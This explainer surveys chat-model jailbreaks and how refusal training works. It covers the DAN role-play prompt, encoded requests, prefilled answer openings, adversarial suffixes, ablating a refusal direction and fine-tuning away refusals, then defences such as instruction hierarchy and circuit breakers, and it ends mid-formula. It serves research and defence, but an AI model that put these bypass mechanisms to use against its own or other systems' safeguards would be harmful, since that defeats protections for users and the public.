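# Jailbreaks of chat models and the filters added around safety training

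## How chat models are taught to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or running a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Users were trading jailbreaks for ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. Developers also add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's message before the model answers, or check the answer before or while the user sees it.

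How well jailbreaks and filters work depends on what a refusal is, which depends on how developers build a chat model.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

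In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including text that describes how to commit a crime. It doesn't reliably answer questions, because another question is also a plausible continuation.

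Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond as an assistant. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with examples from an earlier model, InstructGPT, and trained the new model to imitate them.

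The next step is training on preferences. OpenAI sampled several answers to the same message and had its trainers rank them. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to score answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards answers with high scores. It repeated this process several times. Feedback can also come from AI models. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) lists such feedback, along with human preferences, among the methods used to train GPT-4 and Claude.

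Chat models learn to refuse through fine-tuning. The developer includes examples in which the assistant declines a harmful request, or rewards the model more for declining such requests than for complying. This is usually called safety training. Wei and colleagues count three objectives in the finished model: predicting text, following instructions, and safety. The same weights have to serve all three, and most explanations of jailbreaks start from this fact.

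### A refusal is a shift in probabilities

Safety training makes the tokens that open a refusal likely after a harmful request, and the tokens that open a helpful answer unlikely. It does not install a rule or a list of forbidden subjects to be checked before the model answers.

Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, at least in older models. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to chat versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. Llama-2 began with one of two stock phrases of apology or inability in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with a single stock phrase in 96.7%. The researchers then took the base versions of both models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained, and started their answers with the first words of a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to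 between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.

A model without safety training will usually finish a refusal if the first few words are already written, because text that starts as a refusal tends to continue as one. Much of what safety training has to teach the model is to produce those first few words.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the tendency to refuse by adding up the probabilities that a model gave to 22 typical refusal openings. Across five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the total ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. These figures probably understate the tendency somewhat, since a refusal can open in other ways. After further fine-tuning on harmful examples, the totals dropped to between 0.03 and 0.07.

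In the same study, a simple classifier that read the internal activations of three models that had almost entirely stopped refusing could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones nearly perfectly. This shows that the information that a request is harmful can be present in a model that no longer refuses. It does not prove that the original refusal mechanism survived intact, because Tian and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of each model.

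*Safety Instincts (2025)* reports that when a model refuses, it concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens, and does so from the start of the answer. When it complies with a harmful request, it spreads the probability more widely, and the spread varies from token to token.

Because a chat model picks its tokens partly at random, it can refuse a request one time and answer it the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens. He gave four small open-weight models 876 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and ran each request under 20 different sampling settings. Another language model graded every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The grade changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model tested.

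Part of this comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1.0, the grade changed for 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes these remaining changes to small arithmetic differences in the hardware and to noise in the grading.

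The models were by far the least consistent on requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and almost perfectly consistent on the 15 requests about self-harm. The headline number is therefore less alarming than it looks, because much of it comes from requests where people would also disagree about the harm. Larsen's models were also small, and larger commercial models may well be more consistent. But a model of any size that has been trained well enough to refuse a request 99 times in 100 still answers it once.

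### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues give the definition that much of the later work follows. A prompt P asks for something the model's developer has trained it to refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′, and the jailbreak succeeds if the model responds with an on-topic answer to P. The attacker can use only the chat window, without access to the weights or the developer's standing instructions, and may change P′ after seeing how the model responds.

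Wei and colleagues classify each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. An answer about bath bombs to a question about bombs counts as unclear. The scheme does not measure whether an on-topic answer is correct, though they remark informally that the answers often looked informative and accurate. A jailbreak succeeds, in this sense, when the model gives an on-topic answer instead of refusing, regardless of how much real harm the answer could do.

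The comparison with the plain request matters because the modification achieved nothing if the model would have answered P anyway. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by choosing 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had treated as harmful in red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). For a larger set of 317, they kept only requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer when asked directly. Larsen's results suggest that one try per request is a slightly unreliable baseline, since for one of his models a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time.

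Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while others, as Wei and colleagues note, do not depend on the particular request. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain, such as biology or computer crime. Developers worry most about these because someone who has one can reuse it on new questions and share it with people who have no skill.

Jailbreaking is often confused with prompt injection, but the two differ in who carries out the attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's training. In prompt injection, as the term is used here, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads that text on the user's behalf. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a résumé so that an AI screening tool rates it highly. The recruiter using the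 tool is the victim. An attack can combine jailbreaking and prompt injection. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against an injected instruction that looks harmless in itself.

### ChatGPT and the first jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that slightly rewording a prompt, or trying it again, could change the answer.

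Vice explained in February 2023 that the word "jailbreak" came from phones, where iPhone owners had long used it for removing Apple's restrictions to run unapproved apps. The best-known early case for chat models was "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a role-play prompt that had ChatGPT speak as a character without the usual restrictions. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced it to a post that a 22-year-old college student put on Reddit in December 2022.

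Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They reworded it until it worked again and posted numbered versions. By February 2023 they had reached DAN 5.0, which spread widely. The student and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps one at a time. The company declined to comment on DAN, though its chief technology officer had told The Washington Post in December that it was updating the model every week. An account that Willison (2023) posted on his weblog in March describes one of the methods: OpenAI had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

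Jailbreak prompts soon spread beyond a single forum. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 prompts that 803 user accounts had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023.

### The path of a message through a filtered system

From the day ChatGPT launched, OpenAI supplemented the model's own refusals with a separate moderation program that warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content.

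In a system with filters at both ends, a message travels as follows. The input filter reads the user's message. If it flags the message, the system stops there or sends back a stock reply, and the model never receives the request. Otherwise the message goes to the model, which may still refuse. If the model answers, the output filter reads the answer and can withhold it or cut it off. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole chain as

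Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt and LLM is the chat model. On their definition a jailbreak succeeds only if the prompt passes the inner filter, the answer passes the outer one, and the answer is in fact harmful in the way the attacker wanted.

A chat model's safety can depend heavily on the parts of the system outside the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, according to the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release). Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5 went to the general public with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

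Many filters are classifiers. A classifier gives each text a harm score, say between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold the developer sets. Two measures of a filtered system's performance are its attack success rate and its false positive rate. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content, under a stated grading rule. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter blocks.

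Suppose testers make 200 jailbreak attempts on a model without filters, and 60 of them draw a harmful answer. The attack success rate is 30%. The developer now adds an output filter and runs the same 200 attempts again, together with 10,000 harmless conversations. The figures are invented, but the trade-off is real:

| Threshold | Harmful answers that get through | Attack success rate | Harmless conversations blocked | False positive rate |
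|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 of 200 | 30% | 0 of 10,000 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 12 of 200 | 6% | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a small rate of mistaken blocks affects many people. With a million harmless conversations a day, the stricter setting in the table blocks 30,000 of them and the looser one 2,000. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger on a biology question, the system hands the user over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of questions that set this off was sometimes comically broad.

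The choice of harmless test cases also affects the result. A filter will rarely block a request for a cake recipe, so Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, where a filter is most likely to make a mistake.

Attack success rates need the same care. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic answer as a success, while Larsen counts partial answers separately, so they would report different rates for the same responses. The rate also depends on which part of the system the testers attacked. Xin and colleagues object that earlier evaluations tested the model alone and so may have overstated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice. In the invented example, 30% and 6% are both correct for the same attacks on the same model.

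## Why trained refusal fails on unusual prompts

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests that resemble the training examples. A prompt that differs enough from those examples can still get the model to comply, even when it plainly asks for the same thing. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes in 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and much of the later work uses their terms. Other researchers have since measured which parts of an answer safety training changes, looked for refusal in the model's internal computations, and asked whether training could ever prevent harmful answers whatever the prompt.

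### Competing objectives

With most messages, a chat model can predict text, follow instructions and stay safe at once. Some jailbreaks make these goals conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions to a harmful request. A model that follows those instructions can hardly refuse the request.

Wei and colleagues think that two parts of the training make refusal less likely. Developers penalise a model for turning down harmless instructions, so it tends to follow the ones attached to the request. Once the model has begun to answer cooperatively, pretraining also makes it unlikely to switch suddenly to a refusal, because people rarely write that way. Role-play prompts such as DAN exploit the same conflict with long, detailed instructions. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that some developers also deliberately train models to take on roles.

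Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model would have the same conflict, because the conflict comes from what the training optimises. In OpenAI's published method for InstructGPT, the training score rises when people prefer the answers, falls as the model moves away from the base model, and also depends on how well the model still predicts ordinary text. The last two terms keep the model fluent but also limit how far safety training can change it.

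### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns from internet text to read many languages, file formats and simple codes. The examples that teach it to refuse are far fewer, and most are probably ordinary requests in ordinary prose. If a harmful request is encoded, asks for an unusual output format, or otherwise takes a form that only pretraining covered, the model can understand and answer it but hasn't learned to refuse anything like it.

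Trained refusal can fail because of competing objectives, where the model has learned to refuse a kind of request but something else in its training outweighs the refusal. It can also fail because of mismatched generalization, where the model's refusal training did not extend to the kind of input it receives. A developer can add inputs of that kind to the training examples, but only after someone has thought of them.

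In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) add a third cause, lack of robustness. A model lacks robustness when its safety training included a kind of harmful request, but with too few examples for the model to keep refusing after small changes to the prompt. This category is useful for the nonsense strings that a computer search can find and append to a request, since those strings contain no instruction that could compete with safety. The taxonomy sorts attacks, but the paper includes no experiment to separate the causes. It is also hard to tell whether a commercial model's training included too few examples or none, because the training data are secret.

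### The experiment of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested their two proposed causes by building jailbreaks from them. In late April and early May 2023, they tried 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. One method was a control that left the request unchanged, and four came from a popular website for sharing jailbreaks. They first used their 32 red-teaming requests, then tested the three strongest methods on GPT-4 and Claude with the larger set of 317. GPT-4 had written those requests, and the researchers did not look at them until they had collected their data, so they could not have tuned the methods to them. They graded every response by hand.

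The table gives the share of requests that drew an on-topic answer:

| | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 requests, unchanged | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| 32 requests, best single method | 94% | 84% | 97% |
| 32 requests, at least one method worked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 317 requests, best single method | 93% | 89% | not tested |
| 317 requests, at least one of three methods worked | 96% | 99% | not tested |

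Wei and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded on over 96% of the evaluated requests and on all 32 of the curated ones. These figures count a request as a success if any one of several methods worked. Most of the simple methods, used alone, succeeded on fewer than half of the curated requests. The strongest methods combined several simple ones, and there are far more combinations than a developer could train against one by one.

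Success rates alone do not show why a method works, so the researchers also ran ablations, in which they changed one ingredient of a method and kept the rest. One method for exploiting competing objectives told the model how to begin its answer. It worked on 7 of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and on 2 when the researchers replaced the opening with a neutral greeting. Neither version worked on Claude. Another method set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on 8 requests with GPT-4 and 5 with Claude, and on none with either model when the researchers reversed the rules. These results are decent evidence for competing objectives, though the first comparison supports that explanation only on GPT-4.

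The ablation for mismatched generalization is harder to interpret. When both the request and the answer were in a standard text encoding, the method worked on 11 requests with GPT-4 and 12 with Claude. With only the request encoded, it worked on 3 and 0, and with only the answer encoded, on 2 and 1. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but the difference on GPT-4 is only one request, and on Claude the order is reversed. Encoding both clearly works better than encoding either alone. As they note, the words a model has already written help determine whether it refuses, and encoding the answer disguises those words. The same mechanism operates in the methods based on competing objectives, so this test does not isolate mismatched generalization.

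The comparison between models is better evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were classed as unclear. The more capable GPT-4 could read them, and answered about a third. Its greater ability therefore made it more vulnerable to these requests. By contrast, the most effective role-play prompt from the sharing website worked less often on GPT-4 (75% of requests) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%), and never worked on Claude.

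Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play. The model refused even a harmless control question inside one of these role-play prompts, which suggests it had learned to reject the format as well as harmful content. Other jailbreak methods still worked on it.

All three models date from spring 2023, and their success rates are not a reliable guide to those of current models. The explanation has held up better than the numbers, though Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm the causes they proposed only indirectly, because they could not inspect the internals of commercial models or their training data.

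### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

Qi and colleagues looked at where in an answer safety training has its effect. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ are the tokens of the answer, then

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Training can make the product tiny by making a single factor tiny. Take a harmful answer ten tokens long, with invented probabilities:

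| | First token | Each of the nine later tokens | Whole answer | Rest of the answer, once the first token is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Shallow safety training | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.39 |
| Deep safety training | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

Shallow training makes the harmful answer 500 times rarer in an ordinary test, so it looks successful. But if the answer's first token appears anyway, the rest is as likely to follow as it was before training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

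Researchers took harmful answers to 330 instructions and compared the probabilities that the chat and base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma gave to each next token. In both models, the two versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers then supplied the beginning of the harmful answer to Llama-2's chat version, which produced harmful content in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens and 57% when given the first forty. Few users of commercial chatbots can write part of the model's answer, but anyone running an open-weight model can, and some commercial interfaces have offered the option.

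Shallow alignment also helps explain why further fine-tuning undoes refusal training so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's limited reach beyond the start of an answer to the examples it uses. Human writers do not naturally write answers that begin by helping with a crime and then turn into a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap, because a model that refuses from the first word almost never writes the harmful middle of an answer and so is rarely penalized for it.

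*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that nearly all the learning in refusal training happens at the opening of the refusal. The standard loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the push that training exerts on that token's score equals 1 − p. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. Once the refusal has started, the base model can already continue it, so the next words might each have a probability of 0.95 and receive a push of 0.05.

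Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two common methods of fine-tuning. The proof assumes that the probabilities of later tokens approach 1. When they measured these probabilities in two Llama base models, the values rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off nearer 0.5, partly because a sentence can continue in many equally good ways. In practice, the training signal on later tokens weakens but does not disappear. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens over the course of the answer.

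This account fits well with the competing objectives explanation. Safety training controls how an answer opens, and pretraining controls what follows, so if an instruction changes the opening, the model continues from it as it learned to in pretraining.

### A direction for refusal inside the model

A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern in which certain numbers rise or fall together. For example, suppose each list had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2). The direction from harmless to harmful would be (4, 0), so moving along it would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged.

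Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such differences for 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (weights). In each model they found one direction that governed refusal. Removing it from the activations mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, one of Google's Gemma models responded to a request for three benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

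Removing the direction had little other effect. On a test of general knowledge, the score of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The models already had the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, and refusal was a comparatively simple mechanism on top of it.

If refusal depends on one signal, a jailbreak only has to weaken that signal. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one nonsense string found by computer search. Appending it to harmful requests lowered the refusal signal to about the level of harmless ones, while a random string of the same length left the signal high. The successful string also shifted the focus of several attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, away from the request and towards the string.

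That result came from a single string on a small model. The researchers also warn that their main finding may not hold for commercial models, and that they do not know what the direction represents, which could be harm or danger as easily as refusal.

### A theorem about behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if safety training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will still bring it out. The proof also shows that this prompt need not be very long.

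They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The number α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read any prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem needs these assumptions:

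- α is greater than zero.
- The bad part has an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad part, the logarithm of the ratio between each new sentence's probability under P₋ and under P₊ averages more than some positive number β.

Then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and a length of

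(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough. The logarithms are natural ones.

The reasoning is the same as in updating odds on new evidence. Before the prompt, the odds of the bad part against the good part are α to 1 − α. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies those odds by roughly e^β, so they grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. With β = 5, ε = 0.1 and α at one in a million, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the formula gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough.

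Wolf and colleagues extend the result to several safeguards a developer might add, each of which lengthens the required prompt but leaves it finite. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. The user has to supply more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because each refusal the model writes counts as evidence for the good part. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences.

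Researchers tested whether prompts could make the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 produce disagreeable statements, a much milder behaviour than helping with a crime. Because nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable in its place. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough to make the chat model disagreeable, and the observed number was close to that. They also found that β, which measures how easily a prompt can single out the bad behaviour, was about five times larger in the chat model than in its base version. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

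The theorem proves less than its conclusion suggests. It guarantees that the next sentence is bad, but not that a long and technically correct answer follows. It proves that such a prompt exists, but doesn't give an outsider without access to the bad part a sure way to find it. It also applies only to what the model writes, not to a separate filter that withholds the answer.

The most doubtful assumption is that α stays fixed however long the text becomes. A shallowly trained model nearly satisfies it. In the table of invented probabilities, shallow training makes a harmful answer 500 times less likely at the first token, but does not lower the probability further at later tokens. Deep training lowers it again at every token, so no fixed α would describe it and the theorem would not apply. Wolf and colleagues therefore have a strong argument against the usual kind of safety training, but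 a weaker one against all possible training.

### Harm can register without a refusal

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization predict different activations in the model. If objectives compete, the activations should still represent the request as harmful even though the model fails to refuse. If safety training never covered the input, that representation should be weak or missing. Wei and colleagues could not check this in 2023, but researchers with open-weight models can.

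Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found that harm and refusal are separate signals. They located a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. This may resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues had noticed between their own results and an earlier group's. The earlier group had reported that nonsense strings hardly changed a model's representation of harm, while Arditi and colleagues saw the refusal signal collapse. Both results can be right if the earlier group measured harmfulness and Arditi and colleagues measured refusal.

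*HARC* (2026) compares how three kinds of jailbreak affect the harmfulness and refusal signals. The role-play prompt DAN lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, as expected from competing objectives. Requests disguised as programming tasks lowered both signals to levels much like those of harmless prompts, as expected from mismatched generalization. Prompts that another language model had written and refined fit neither explanation. They pushed the harmfulness signal below zero and activated the refusal signal, yet the jailbreaks still succeeded. This result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a strong refusal signal is enough to produce a refusal.

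Once a model has started a harmful answer, its activations often indicate again that the content is harmful. *HARC* found that both signals returned strongly while the model was answering the role-play and machine-written prompts, but too late to change the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful answers become easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they get longer. The information is clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and read the activations there. Tian and colleagues found similar information in the activations of small models that were giving harmful answers after fine-tuning had removed their refusals.

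There is also some direct evidence of competition inside the model. According to *SpecCloak* (2026), Deng and colleagues found that attention heads that favour continuing the text compete with heads tied to safety.

Much of the newer evidence for mismatched generalization is still behavioural. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that a single technique broke through the refusals of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in one of seven categories of harm, while a combination of techniques did so in five. The test was small, and competing objectives could also explain the result.

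### Early words matter most, but later ones can undo a refusal

If safety training affects only the first few tokens of a response, those tokens should determine whether the model refuses, and a model that has written the opening of a refusal should keep refusing. Recent experiments support a looser version of the first prediction and contradict the second.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) gave small open-weight models from three families a cooperative opening to their answers. Refusals fell to chance level. A linear probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text, still gave these requests harm scores as high as those of requests the models had refused. Kwon then restored refusal in 42% of cases by strengthening the harm signal across the first half of the answer, as many as by strengthening it across the whole answer. Strengthening it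 across the second half restored refusal in only 6% of cases, even at double strength.

Those numbers support the idea that the decision comes early. But the same intervention restored only 9% when applied just at the very start of the answer, so the decisive stretch in these models was longer than the few tokens Qi and colleagues emphasised.

Lyu and colleagues found that a model can abandon a refusal even after many tokens of refusing. When they inserted a short harmful passage into the refusal, the model could continue from that passage instead. They conclude that depth is only part of the problem. A language model tends to continue whatever it has just written, which protects a refusal only until something interrupts it. Like the supplied openings, this test requires control over the model's side of the conversation, so it is better evidence about the mechanism than about what an ordinary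 user could do through a chat window.

Shallow alignment results from particular training methods, and other methods can change it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which extended the effect of safety training much further into the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but its method moves the change that training makes into an assessment the model writes before deciding whether to answer.

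### More than one direction

Researchers have also found the refusal direction in newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts one from Qwen3-8B and one from Llama-3.1-8B, and checks that they behave as expected by adding and removing them. Later evidence gives less support to the claim that a model has only one such direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), also summarised in *Minionese*, found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the question is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and those concerned with safety and content policy lay closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between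 refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of internal features that all refusals share, while other features shape the style of each kind.

A shared core would explain the original result, since one well-chosen direction could capture enough of it to switch refusal on or off, but that direction would not be the whole mechanism. Kwon could read the decision to refuse from the activations of small models, but found that it was spread across many components and that no single direction controlled it cleanly.

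## What further safety training repairs and what it leaves open

Developers have tried to repair trained refusal with more training. They can add jailbreaks to the training examples, teach the model to rank instructions by their source, disrupt the activations that produce harmful answers, or train the model to reason over a written policy before it answers. Attack success rates usually fell sharply in the tests that accompanied these methods, but independent tests are scarcer and mostly less favourable.

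### Adding known jailbreaks to the training data

The simplest repair is to collect jailbreaks that work, pair them with refusals, and train on the pairs. The model then becomes likely to refuse similar prompts, much as Claude v1.3 apparently learned to reject role-play. It is less clear how much this helps against other kinds of jailbreaks.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compared two versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. One had ordinary refusal training. The second had training against the nonsense strings that a computer search can produce. The table gives the attack success rates:

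| Class of attack | Ordinary refusal training | Trained against nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| Nonsense strings | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| Supplied opening to the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Prompts that another model wrote and refined | 69.5% | 59.9% |

The extra training nearly stopped the attack it targeted and seems to have helped against handwritten jailbreaks too, but it did little against prompts that another model had refined. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary version was a weak baseline, answering more than half of the plain requests, and because Zou and colleagues were presenting a rival method. The version with extra training was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.0 on a ten-point test of chat quality, against 7.6 for the ordinary version.

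### Ranking instructions by source

The company running a chat service writes a system message with standing instructions for the model, the user writes requests, and tools such as web search return text from strangers. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models gave all this text the same authority, like an operating system that lets any program run with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system messages priority over user messages, and user messages priority over text from tools.

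Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Start with the set of all possible responses and go down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the i-th party's instructions allow, then the set still open to the model is

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, or Bᵢ₋₁ if that intersection is empty

Suppose a system message tells the model to act only as a car salesman. If a user asks for answers in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions by giving its sales talk in Spanish. If the user instead tells the model to become a gardening adviser, no response can follow both instructions, and the model should ignore the user's instruction.

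Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and placed the pieces at different ranks. The model had to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it had to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or refuse if it could not proceed. They deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, but still reported that robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%.

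That transfer is useful because many jailbreaks contradict no explicit instruction, but a developer can create a contradiction by writing a safety policy into the system message. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with GPT-5-Mini after a new round of training on conflicts. During that training, a second model wrote a conflicting message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it based on the result. The attacks therefore got harder as the model improved, unlike a fixed collection of jailbreaks. The tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program could grade them reliably.

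Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the answers remained about as helpful. The retrained model did slightly worse in ordinary use, winning 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's older model o1, down from 71%.

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, have since tested this ability in models from across the industry. In *IH-Benchmark*, they ran 2,323 conflicts five times each on 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's request over text from a tool in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Many of the conflicts are over things like a forbidden word or a required format, so the scores measure obedience to the ranking more than resistance to dangerous requests.

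The wording of the system message still made a large difference. In directly comparable cases, the models followed a rule 78.3% of the time when the message only stated it, and 93.2% of the time when the message also included an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. A model that had fully learned the ranking would follow the rule without that reminder. The training data may be part of the reason. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) points out that existing training sets lack cases in which two parties set the model different goals, and that current models handle those cases poorly.

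### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues designed their method, circuit breakers, to work without recognising the attack. Whatever prompt an attacker uses, the model must produce activations associated with harmful content in order to write it. Circuit breakers change those activations.

The training uses two sets of text. One consists of harmful answers, in many cases without the requests that led to them, so that the model's existing refusals do not get in the way. The other consists of ordinary conversations and correct refusals. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training, and the method compares their activations. On harmful text it minimises

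max(0, cos(a, a′))

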